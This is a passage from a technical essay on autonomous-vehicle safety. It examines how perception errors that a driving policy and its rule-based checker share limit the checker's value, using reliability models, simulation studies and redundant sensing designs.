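The action the policy chooses from the reported state must be almost as good on the real road, within a tolerance ε, as the action it would have chosen with perfect information. A sensing system is "probably approximately correct" if this holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Engineers can set several pairs of ε and δ so that large mistakes must be much rarer than small ones.

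Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 30 m/s with a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. If the vehicle is in the same lane and the car cannot change lanes, the car must start braking at 3 m/s² or more. If the vehicle is on the side of the road, strong braking is unnecessary. The two positions are 5 m apart, only 3.3 per cent of the distance to the vehicle, but confusing them changes whether the car brakes hard. An error of 15 m along the road would raise the required braking only from 3 to 3.3 m/s². They therefore measure sideways position in lane widths and use percentage errors only for distances along the lane.

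The paper applies this test to ride comfort and uses a simpler definition of error for safety. A safety-critical miss is a dangerous situation that the sensing system classes as safe, and a safety-critical ghost is a safe situation that it classes as dangerous. The stopped car in the 20 m/s example is a safety-critical miss between 68.2 and 43.2 m, even though it is on the object list throughout. The paper's target is at most one accident per billion hours from such mistakes or from hardware and software failures.

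The test for comfort averages over recordings of human driving, so engineers can repeat it after a software update without new road driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that any reasonable policy would encounter much the same scenes. But a checker exists partly to guard against unreasonable policies, which might encounter different ones. If a faulty policy repeatedly drives too close to lorries, the car will depend on the detector's accuracy at distances that rarely appear in the recordings of human driving.

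A test designed for checkers compares the actions the rules permit in the world as perception reports it with those they permit in the real world. In *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, Czarnecki calls a misperception irrelevant to safety if the rules permit the same actions in both worlds, and a potential risk if they permit an action in the reported world that they forbid in the real one.

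The result of this test depends on when it is applied. With the stopped car, the rules permit the same actions in both worlds until the gap falls to 68.2 m. Below 43.2 m they do so again, because they require braking in both. The error therefore counts as a risk for only 1.25 seconds, and the crash happens more than two seconds after that. An engineer who compared the permitted actions just before the impact would find no difference.

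Other researchers have built the same idea into tools. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) marks a missed object as safety-critical if it is closer than the RSS distance. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) estimates risk while the car is driving. When a monitor detects a perception failure, the software constructs another plausible version of the scene and estimates how much riskier the planned motion would be there. It can then decide whether to trigger a safety manoeuvre based on the error's effect on the plan, regardless of the error's size. The software cannot assess failures that the monitor misses.

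### How many crashes begin with perception

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) offers some evidence that most crashes begin with bad planning around correctly detected objects. The study examined DiffusionDrive, an end-to-end policy, in simulated scenes with another road user on a collision course. In 95.9 per cent of the collisions, the network had detected the other road user. For a second policy, SparseDrive, the figure was 95.8 per cent.

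The definition of "detected" is generous, however. An object counted as detected if the network found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 m. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs the whole 35 m to stop, even with a half-second response and braking at 8 m/s². The definition also doesn't require the reported speed to be correct, so a stopped car reported as moving would count. The 95.9 per cent figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on what a rule using the same detections could have prevented in those scenes.

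*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tested controllers that were safe when they had correct information. The car completed all 54 test scenarios safely with exact data from the CARLA simulator, but only 9 with a learned perception system. In the other 45, it hit the vehicle ahead, left its lane or failed in a similar way.

The results are compatible because the share of crashes that begin with perception errors depends on how good the planning is. A checker that removes planning errors raises this share among the crashes that remain. With end-to-end policies, poor input can also affect the trajectory and the object list differently. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a University of Waterloo thesis, describes these policies' loss of safety as unpredictable in bad weather or after image distortion or sensor failure.

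### A guard that reads the network's own output

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested what a checker can achieve when nearly all its information comes from the policy it supervises. The policy is TransFuser v6, a later version of the end-to-end network in the previous section. It combines camera, lidar and radar data to predict a path and a target speed. Without retraining the policy, the team added a guard that examines each command immediately before the car carries it out.

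The guard reads the network's object detections, its semantic map of the surroundings seen from above, and its planned waypoints. All three come from the same forward pass, the single run through the network that produces the command. The guard also reads the radar returns, which the policy uses too. Five rules turn this information into limits:

- do not hit an obstacle on the planned path
- keep to the speed limit
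- stop at red lights
- yield to pedestrians who are in the crossing area or about to enter it
- do not steer too sharply for the current speed

Like other safety filters, the guard changes a rejected command as little as possible. When rules conflict, the strictest one applies.

The collision rule first discards obstacles outside a corridor around the policy's planned path, so that the car does not brake for parked cars or for oncoming traffic on a bend. If the waypoints steer around an obstacle, the corridor narrows and the guard allows the manoeuvre. This prevents many false alarms, but it makes the guard depend on the policy's planned path as well as its perception.

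For the obstacles that remain, the rule calculates a stopping distance based on RSS, but without the assumption that the car accelerates during its response time. With the values from the 20 m/s example, it would require 35 m instead of 43.2 m and would lack the slack that absorbed the 4 m position error. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues partly compensate by choosing conservative braking rates. The guard also keeps a confirmed obstacle in memory for a short time if it is no longer detected, which helps with intermittent detection.

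The evaluation used Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair present the same hazard on the same road, one with familiar objects and layouts and the other with unfamiliar ones. Each route was run with three random seeds. The benchmark reports a driving score and a success rate, which counts only routes the car completes cleanly.

| Measure | Policy alone | With guard |
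|---|---|---|
| Success rate, familiar scenes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Success rate, unfamiliar scenes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score, familiar scenes | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Driving score, unfamiliar scenes | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Routes with a pedestrian collision | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Routes with a collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Routes with a vehicle collision | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with a penalty for driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

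The guard helped most in unfamiliar scenes. It prevented roughly half the collisions with pedestrians and fixed objects, but it also slowed driving and raised the timeout rate by 5 to 8 percentage points. The driving score hardly changed on unfamiliar routes because it penalises a stalled car as well as a crash. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome. On a second benchmark, Bench2Drive, the guard reduced the policy's success rate from 99 per cent of routes to 94.8 per cent.

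The numbers of collisions are small. In 300 runs, the figures would correspond to 19 pedestrian collisions without the guard and 9 with it, and to 14 vehicle collisions without it and 10 with it. The difference in vehicle collisions could easily be chance. In the main comparison, the unguarded policy's scores come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, whereas the team ran the guarded version itself. Both used the same weights and protocol, but differences between computers or simulator runs could account for part of the gain.

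In one scene, the policy accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road. The guard stopped the car because one branch of its collision rule treats any solid radar return on the planned path as an obstacle, whatever its class. The policy also received the radar data, but the guard did not depend on the network to recognise the wall. This shows that a crude second reading of the same data can catch a perception error. The study does not report how many collisions were prevented by this radar branch and how many by the rules applied to the network's detections.

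Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe the guard's corrections as safe by construction if perception reports the hazard correctly. They chose not to measure perception quality and don't report how many hazards both the detections and the radar branch missed. Their example of the guard's limits is a planning problem, in which the policy drove into the oncoming lane and the guard could only stop the car. The improvement on unfamiliar scenes therefore shows that the network often had the information it needed but drove badly anyway, or that the radar supplied what was missing. How often each happened is unknown.

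### Making the rules allow for uncertainty

Perception software can also estimate the uncertainty of its output. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the rules, mentions several ways to use information about uncertainty, such as confidence scores from neural networks and disagreements between types of sensor.

*PURSS* (2020), short for Perceptual Uncertainty Aware Responsibility Sensitive Safety, replaces each exact measurement with a range, much as the Safety Force Field does. In their slides on the method, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues consider a front car with a measured speed of 30 m/s and a standard deviation of 1 m/s. The range is 29 to 31 m/s at 68 per cent confidence and 28 to 32 m/s at 95 per cent. Together, such ranges describe a set of possible worlds, and the self-driving car may take only actions that are safe in all of them. A higher confidence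 level makes the set larger and the self-driving car more cautious.

The table shows the effect of using a 95 per cent range for the front car's speed, measured at 20 m/s. The lower end of the range is the relevant one for the car following at 20 m/s.

| Standard deviation of the measured speed | Lowest speed in the range | RSS distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 20 m/s | 43.2 m |
| 1 m/s | 18 m/s | 47.9 m |
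| 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 61.9 m |
| 10 m/s | 0 m/s | 68.2 m |

The method works well when the perception software reports high uncertainty. If the car in front is stationary but the software estimates its speed at 20 m/s with a standard deviation of 10 m/s, the rule keeps the right distance. If the software gives the same wrong speed with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the rule adds less than 5 m to the following distance and the automated car still crashes.

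PURSS treats classes in a similar way. In Czarnecki's example, the car first checks whether anything is blocking the lane, then whether it is a moving vehicle or a fixed obstacle. If the car is almost certain of the first answer but much less certain of the second, it uses the broader category and takes an action that would be safe in either case, such as preparing to stop. Czarnecki would require the first answer to be wrong no more than once in a billion, with distance accurate to 5 cm, but would accept one error in 10,000 for the second.

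Salay and colleagues acknowledge that greater caution may slow the car's progress and leave that trade-off for later work. They also say that a network's own uncertainty must be calibrated if it is to be used. For example, out of a large number of detections given 90 per cent confidence, about 90 per cent should be correct. In slides that predate the published paper, Czarnecki doubted that engineers could show machine learning to be as certain as collision avoidance requires. He thought machine learning was more useful for anticipating risks further ahead.

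Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, choose a safe distance so that the probability that the true safe distance is larger stays below a threshold. Suppose perception gives a 95 per cent chance that the front car is moving at 20 m/s and a 5 per cent chance that it is stationary. A threshold of 10 per cent then requires a distance of 43.2 m, while a threshold of 1 per cent requires 68.2 m. In a simulated motorway merge, they found that they could adjust the balance between safety and performance by changing the risk threshold and the amount of uncertainty.

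A newer approach estimates perception errors from test data instead of relying on the network's own estimates. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* links each perception output to the set of true states that could have produced it, and uses this set to correct the input to the controller. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe. In the other 12, the true state lay outside the set, so the safety theorem did not apply. The result is encouraging for the kinds of error found in the test data, but the car remains exposed to other kinds.

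Using perception confidence can also make a checker less safe. The guard on TransFuser v6 weakens its red-light rule when confidence in the light is low, so that a doubtful detection slows the car gradually instead of stopping it abruptly. This makes the ride smoother when the detection is false, but it also makes the car brake less for a real red light detected with low confidence. PURSS would instead treat a possibly red light as red.

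### Why a confident miss stays hidden

All these methods widen a margin around an object that perception has reported. An object that the detector misses has no position, speed or confidence score, so there is no margin to widen. Calibration does not solve this. Suppose a detector reports 1,000 pedestrians, each with 99 per cent confidence, and 990 of them are real. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated even if it missed another 200 pedestrians.

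A system could also report its confidence that a stretch of road is empty, and the rules could forbid the car to enter until that confidence was high enough. Czarnecki's requirement for the "nothing in the lane" category amounts to this. But the same network that failed to recognise the pedestrian would produce the confidence score, and the score would be high for the same reason that she is missing from the object list. Running several similar networks and looking for disagreement helps only if at least one of them detects her.

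*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) found that detection confidence was a poor guide to risk, even for objects its mobile robots did detect. Across 973 detections, higher confidence went with slightly higher risk, and a margin based on confidence would have given the smallest buffer to the closest and most dangerous class of object. The lowest confidence score in each cycle accounted for 9 per cent of the variation in risk, while the distance to the nearest obstacle accounted for 37 per cent. The designers treated detections without a usable score as maximally uncertain, but more than half the cycles contained no detection and therefore no score.

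Another approach assumes a certain rate of missed detections from the start. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) treats failed detections as a separate problem from noisy measurements. It assigns a probability of detecting an unsafe area from each relative position and uses this to limit a robot's speed until it has gathered enough observations, since a slower robot gets more chances to detect a hazard.

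The benefit depends on how much new information each observation adds. In the earlier case of the stopped vehicle, a crash required fourteen missed frames in a row. If each frame had an independent 10 per cent chance of a miss, this would happen once in 100 trillion approaches. But consecutive frames show the same vehicle in nearly the same light and from nearly the same angle. If the detector fails because it was never trained on images of a lorry lying on its side, it may fail on every frame.

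A separate network may recognise some of these failures. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) compares a detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model and uses the difference to predict when the detector has missed a person. The method is designed to catch cases in which the detector's features look normal, where confidence scores are least useful. However, if both networks receive the same camera image, neither can detect a pedestrian completely hidden by glare.

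## The probability that planner and checker fail together

The probability that the policy and the checker both fail in a hazardous encounter is

P(both fail) = P(policy fails) × P(checker fails | policy fails)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The policy fails if it proposes an unsafe command, and the checker fails if it would approve one. If the two are independent, the last term equals the checker's failure rate over all encounters.

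Suppose the policy fails in one encounter in 1,000. In 5 per cent of those cases, or one encounter in 20,000, the cause is a perception error that also makes the checker fail. In all other encounters, the checker fails one time in 1,000. Its overall failure rate is then 0.105 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, a difference that would be hard to detect by testing randomly chosen encounters. But the policy and the checker fail together in about one encounter in 20,000, compared with about one in a million if their failures were independent.

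### How many unsafe proposals get through

Let *s* be the share of the policy's unsafe proposals that come from shared perception errors the checker cannot see. It approves all of these. Let *c* be its coverage of the rest. The rest make up 1 − *s* of the total, and the checker lets through 1 − *c* of them, so the share of unsafe proposals left uncaught is

*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)

| Shared perception errors (*s*) | Coverage of the rest (*c*) | Unsafe proposals left | Reduction |
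|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1,000-fold |
| 1% | 99.9% | 1.1% | 91-fold |
| 5% | 99% | 6.0% | 17-fold |
| 5% | 99.9% | 5.1% | 20-fold |
| 5% | 100% | 5.0% | 20-fold |
| 20% | 99.9% | 20.1% | 5-fold |

If *s* is 5 per cent, a checker that catches 99.9 per cent of the other unsafe proposals reduces the total about twentyfold, compared with a thousandfold if *s* were zero. Proving its rules perfect would add almost nothing, because the checker would still miss the 5 per cent.

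Nobody has published a value of *s* for a car on the road. The simulation results in the previous section suggest a very wide range. Under a generous definition of detection, DiffusionDrive's network had missed the other road user in 4.1 per cent of its crashes, whereas perception errors caused every failure of the controllers that were safe with exact data. So 5 per cent is towards the favourable end of that range.

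The value of *s* also changes as the policy improves. If a policy makes 1,000 unsafe proposals, 50 from shared perception errors and 950 from bad planning, a checker that catches 99.9 per cent of the planning errors and none of the perception errors lets through about 51. If engineers then retrain the policy and remove nine-tenths of the planning errors, 145 unsafe proposals remain and the checker lets through about 50. The policy is much better, but the car is hardly safer, and the checker now reduces the number of unsafe proposals by a factor of less than three.

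### Multiplying the failure rates of two channels

Developers use similar arithmetic to argue for duplicate sensing. In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, written for Intel, Weast (2020) proposes two sensing channels, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar, each good enough to drive the car alone. He puts the probability that a human driver causes an injury accident at 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If each channel fails that often and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with probability 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even if every such failure caused a crash, the crash rate would be 50,000 times lower than the human rate of injury accidents.

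Weast's multiplication is correct, but he assumes independence without showing it. His examples of failures, mud on a camera lens and metal plates that confuse a radar, would each affect only one channel, but heavy snow could affect both. If 1 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that also makes the other channel fail, these shared failures alone would add 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The joint rate would then be about 500 times the independent figure, and the car would be 100 times better than a human driver instead of 50,000 times.

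Common causes could account for at most one channel failure in 50,000 without more than doubling the joint failure rate of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A channel that fails once in 50,000 hours would need 2.5 billion hours of driving to produce 50,000 failures. At Weast's rate, a single joint failure would take the same number of hours on average. Testing the channels separately therefore reduces the driving needed only if engineers have good reason, apart from the driving data, to believe the channels fail independently.

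Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached a similar conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that such programs fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high, and that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

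Weast gives each channel a mean time between failures of 10⁴ hours and multiplies the two to get 10⁸ hours for the pair. But the product is in hours squared, and to get a time one has to divide it by the length of the window within which both channels must fail. Weast's figure is therefore correct only for a window of one hour.

| Window | Chance that one channel fails within it | Mean time between joint failures, if independent |
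|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 360 billion hours |
| 1 hour | 10⁻⁴ | 100 million hours |
| 24 hours | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 4.2 million hours |

The window should be roughly as long as a failure lasts. Perception may lose a pedestrian for a second, whereas mud can stay on a lens all day. The hourly calculation is therefore far too pessimistic for brief failures and too optimistic for lasting ones. With lasting failures, the system would miss Weast's target of 10⁷ hours. If common causes account for 1 per cent of failures, however, both channels fail together about once in a million hours whatever the window, which also misses the target.

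Weast says the car with 10⁸ hours between failures is 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but it would be 2,000 times safer by his own figure of 50,000 hours between human accidents.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence long before anyone applied it to cars. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs them all and takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

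Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine write 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a reference program that had already gone through several million tests.

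Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. Yet at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 inputs with more than one failure. The difference is far too large to be due to chance.

A pair of programs is a closer parallel to a policy and its checker. The published counts imply that a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and that a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. If a pair needed only one correct program to succeed, the second program would have reduced failures about 54-fold, compared with about 1,900-fold if the programs had failed independently.

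Some of the shared faults were mistakes in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37. The first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. Having been taught at the same university does not explain such coincidences, because the shared faults found in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities.

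Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend beyond the problem they studied, and their programs had at most about 1,000 lines. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the work, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately. The tutorial *Modeling software design diversity* also rejects the assumption that versions fail independently. It finds clear evidence that diversity improves reliability, but no agreement about how much.

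A neural network and a short set of distance rules have much less in common than the experiment's 27 Pascal programs, so they are less likely to contain the same mistake. But every program in the experiment received correct input, so faulty sensors did not contribute to the tenfold excess of joint failures.

### Inputs that are hard for every version

Programs can fail together even if their authors never meet and share no code. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain this with a function θ(*x*), the proportion of all the programs people might write for a task that would fail on input *x*. Two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

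P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average and Var the variance. The first term is the product that independence predicts. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in any other case two randomly chosen programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40 per cent of the time under one condition and 60 per cent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26 per cent of the time, instead of the 25 per cent expected if they were independent.

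Joint failures exceed the number predicted by independence by much more when a few inputs are very hard. Suppose 1 per cent of encounters are difficult for a policy, for example because of low sun, and it fails in 5 per cent of those and 0.01 per cent of the rest. Suppose the same rates hold for a checker. Each then fails in about 0.06 per cent of all encounters, but the number of joint failures depends on whether the same encounters are difficult for both.

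| Difficult encounters | Joint failures per million encounters |
|---|---|
| The same for policy and checker | 25 |
| Unrelated | 0.36 |
| Never the same for policy and checker | 0.11 |

When the same encounters are difficult for both the planner and the checker, their joint failure rate is 70 times the product of their individual failure rates, even though they fail independently within any one encounter.

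Eckhardt and Lee had no data for their own numerical example, so they invented a distribution of difficulty in which all programs handle about 99 per cent of inputs correctly. With this distribution, a majority vote among five versions reduces failures by about two orders of magnitude, while the independence model predicts a reduction of more than five orders. Bringing the failure probability below 10⁻⁹ takes 17 versions, compared with 5 under the independence model.

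Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own pattern of hard inputs, θ_A and θ_B, and the probability of joint failure becomes

P(both fail) = *p*_A *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the two methods then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. The last row of the table is an example of negative covariance.

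This is the best theoretical argument for making a checker different from the policy. However, the benefit comes from the two tending to fail on different inputs, and different code does not guarantee that when they share perception.

### A complex channel paired with a simple one

These models assume that both components sometimes fail. A short set of rules might never fail, and *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that this possibility makes the calculation much simpler. The work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to have a failure probability of at most one in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and simple enough that it might contain no design faults.

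Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let *p*_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning it has at least one flaw that could cause a critical failure. The system cannot fail if B is perfect. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that it fails whenever A does. The probability that the system fails is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.

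Whether B has a flaw is a fixed fact about B and does not change from one demand to the next. When A fails, the demand was probably a hard one, but this is no evidence about whether B has a flaw. The two events are independent once *p*_A and *p*_B are known, so

P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

The probabilities can be multiplied here even if A's failures are spread unevenly over the demands. This is the best case for a rule-based checker. If a policy fails in one encounter in 1,000 and engineers are 99 per cent sure that their checker is perfect, the probability that both fail in an encounter is at most one in 100,000.

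In practice, assessors do not know either probability exactly, and one discovery can change their view of both. If A fails a test because someone misunderstood the safety requirements, B may rest on the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby put all such worries into a separate probability *C* that both channels are certain to fail:

P(system fails) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*_A × *P*_B

Here *P*_A and *P*_B are the assessors' estimates, assuming no common fault. If *C* is 10⁻⁵, *P*_A is 10⁻³ and *P*_B is 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and half of that comes from *C*. Making B ten times less likely to be imperfect lowers the bound to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. UK guidance for civil nuclear power recommends that assessors claim no less than 10⁻⁵ for common causes, so further work on the channels soon stops improving the claim.

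A driving checker is closer to what Littlewood and Rushby call a monitor, which watches a system that operates all the time. For this arrangement they give the bound

failure rate ≤ *M* + *F* × *P*_B

*M* is the rate of failures from mechanisms that the system and the monitor share, such as sensors, and *F* is the rate of the system's other failures. This expression has the same form as *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*), with the probability that the monitor is imperfect in place of 1 − *c*. Littlewood and Rushby expect *M* to be much smaller than *F* and think good design can keep it small. That is reasonable for a fuel system with a few gauges, but in a car whose planner and checker share perception, *M* includes every crash that begins with an object missing from the perception system's list.

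### A perfect checker with wrong inputs

Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that a perfect monitor can still do harm if the property it checks is a poor sign of danger. On American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data. The Airbus A300 had stalled and really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as specified, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover.

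How well a property matches the real event varies from one occasion to the next. Littlewood and Rushby therefore say that engineers should measure this match as reliability and not include it in the claim of perfection. In RSS, the property is that the *reported* gap exceeds the safe distance, and the real event is that the *actual* gap does. How well they match depends on the accuracy of the perception output at that moment.

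The proof of independence fails here because it relies on A's failure being no evidence about B. If the policy drives towards a pedestrian because perception missed her, its failure is strong evidence that the checker's input is wrong too. The bound still applies to the checker's rules and code, where it supports a strong claim. For errors in the input, engineers would have to measure Littlewood and Miller's covariance. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, as a reminder that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse design. A poor algorithm for removing spikes from angle-of-attack readings caused the accident, and that software had no diverse backup.

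Designers can also create dependence while trying to prevent false alarms. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfers could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device measured fuel levels and could raise a warning, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to avoid false warnings, since the main computers had better data. The corridor rule in the TransFuser v6 guard involves a similar trade-off.

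### A model of road hazards

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) calculate how failures of perception and planning combine with road hazards to cause accidents. Their simulated car moves at random among eight states, defined by whether it is on open road or at an intersection, above or below 15 m/s, and braking for a hazard or not. They used recordings of human driving to estimate how often the car changes state. When a hazard appears, perception either detects it at once or misses it for an average of 0.8 to 2.9 seconds, depending on the state.

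The team then varied the failure rates. The probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours of driving was about 0.1 per cent when perception overlooked one hazard in 1,000 and the planner never failed after timely detection. It was 1.2 per cent when perception was perfect and the planner's failure rate was 10⁻⁵. In a study that combined both kinds of failure, raising the planner's failure rate after late detection from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ made almost no difference. Popov and colleagues conclude that the planner's reliability after timely detection matters most, because perception and planning rarely fail on the same hazard.

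This conclusion depends heavily on values the team assumed. They had no measurements of how often a car crashes after detecting a hazard on time or late, and they say some of these rates may be impossible to measure accurately. The model's other rates are per hour, and its hazards last for seconds. If the accident rates are also per hour, even the highest, 10⁻³, means roughly a one-in-a-million chance of a crash after each late detection. That seems far too low, given that in the earlier RSS example, a car that first detected a stopped vehicle at 40 m and braked at the required minimum hit it at 12.6 m/s.

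The combined study also assumes that perception always detects an overlooked hazard before an accident can happen, so it excludes misses that last until impact. Popov and colleagues themselves call perception failure rates of one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 very optimistic. The model also gives the planner and its safety monitor a single failure rate, so it cannot show how often the two fail together. It is mainly useful for identifying which quantities developers most need to measure.

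### Measuring the shared failures

A developer could estimate *s* by fault injection, deliberately introducing faults and recording what the system does. The test needs hazardous encounters in which the true position and speed of every object are known, in a realistic simulator or on a test track with instrumented vehicles and dummies.

The test should introduce faults through the raw sensor data, such as glare, fog, dirt on a lens, lost lidar points or an unfamiliar object. Deleting a pedestrian from the object list would assume the dependence the test is supposed to measure. An end-to-end policy, for example, might still react to the pedestrian in the camera image.

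Whenever the policy proposes a command that is unsafe given the true positions, the engineers run the checker twice, once with the reported objects and once with the true ones.

| Checker with reported objects | Checker with true objects | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Rejects | The checker works |
| Approves | Rejects | A perception error conceals the danger, so the case counts towards *s* |
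| Approves | Approves | The rules or their settings have a gap, so the case lowers *c* |
| Rejects | Approves | A perception error happens to help |

The cases counted towards *s* may include some in which the policy would have driven badly even with correct information. They belong in the count because the checker would have let those proposals through anyway. If such cases are common, the simple formula is too crude and the engineers should report all four counts.

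Injected faults are much more frequent than real ones, so the engineers must weight the results by how often each condition occurs in normal driving. The invented figures below illustrate how much this weighting can matter.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Unsafe proposals per 10,000 encounters | Share that the checker cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 90% | 10 | 2% |
| Rain at night | 9% | 40 | 10% |
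| Low sun | 1% | 200 | 40% |

In normal driving, this policy makes 14.6 unsafe proposals per 10,000 encounters. Perception errors hide 1.34 of them from the checker, so *s* is 9 per cent. Low sun accounts for 60 per cent of the hidden cases, although it affects only one encounter in 100. Testing only on clear days would give an *s* of 2 per cent, and testing equally often in each of the three conditions would give 34 per cent.

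If 50 of 1,000 unsafe proposals count towards *s*, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3.7 to 6.5 per cent. The engineers should count only one proposal from each encounter, because commands a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same case. To show that *s* is below 0.1 per cent, they would need about 3,000 unsafe proposals with none concealed. A simulator could produce that many, whereas confirming Weast's joint failure rate on the road would take billions of hours.

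The estimate covers only the faults that the engineers thought of and the simulator can reproduce. A developer can look for others in recorded drives, but must then establish the true positions of objects using better sensors or human labellers. If the labels come from the car's own perception network, any pedestrian it missed will also be missing from the labels, and the estimate of *s* will be too low.

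## Giving the checker its own sensing

A checker with its own view of the road can reject a plan to drive towards a pedestrian the policy's perception has missed. Designers can give it different sensors, a different way of interpreting the same sensor data, or information from outside the car. Each approach removes some of the causes of failure that the checker and the policy share, and leaves others.

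### Mobileye's two channels

Many automated cars merge their sensor data before they build a picture of the road. For example, a camera may identify an object as a van while lidar measures its distance. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* calls such sensors complementary, not redundant, because each provides only part of the information.

Mobileye puts cameras in one sensing channel and radar and lidar in another. Each channel has to detect everything that matters for driving and build its own complete world model. The company has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that uses only radar and lidar. In the production design, the cameras are the main channel, and the radar and lidar channel provides extra safety.

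According to Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), RSS also checks each world model separately. If the cameras miss a stopped car, RSS will permit acceleration in the camera model but require braking in the radar-lidar model. This disagreement shows that something is wrong. A single merged object list would either contain the stopped car or omit it, and there would be no second list to compare it with.

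In Mobileye's *When it comes to AV safety experience counts*, Shashua argues that fusing the sensors is bad for safety. Fusion does have the advantage of combining weak evidence. A faint radar return and a blurred shape in the camera image may together indicate a pedestrian, while two separate channels might each discard their own signal as too weak.

Mobileye also uses different algorithms within each channel. The camera channel recognises vehicles by their appearance and locates them by triangulating between cameras. Triangulation could detect a lorry on its side that is unlike anything in the training images, but glare that blinds the cameras would make both methods fail.

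The company says that splitting perception by sensor type makes the two channels more independent, which is plausible. It then multiplies their probabilities of missing a critical object, as Weast does.

### How much testing two or three channels save

Separate channels are commercially attractive mainly because they promise to make testing affordable. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) considers requirements for automated perception that are 20 to 1,000 times stricter than the human rate of fatal accidents. Showing by road driving that a system meets them would take about 15 billion to 2.3 trillion kilometres without a fatal accident, depending on the requirement and the confidence level.

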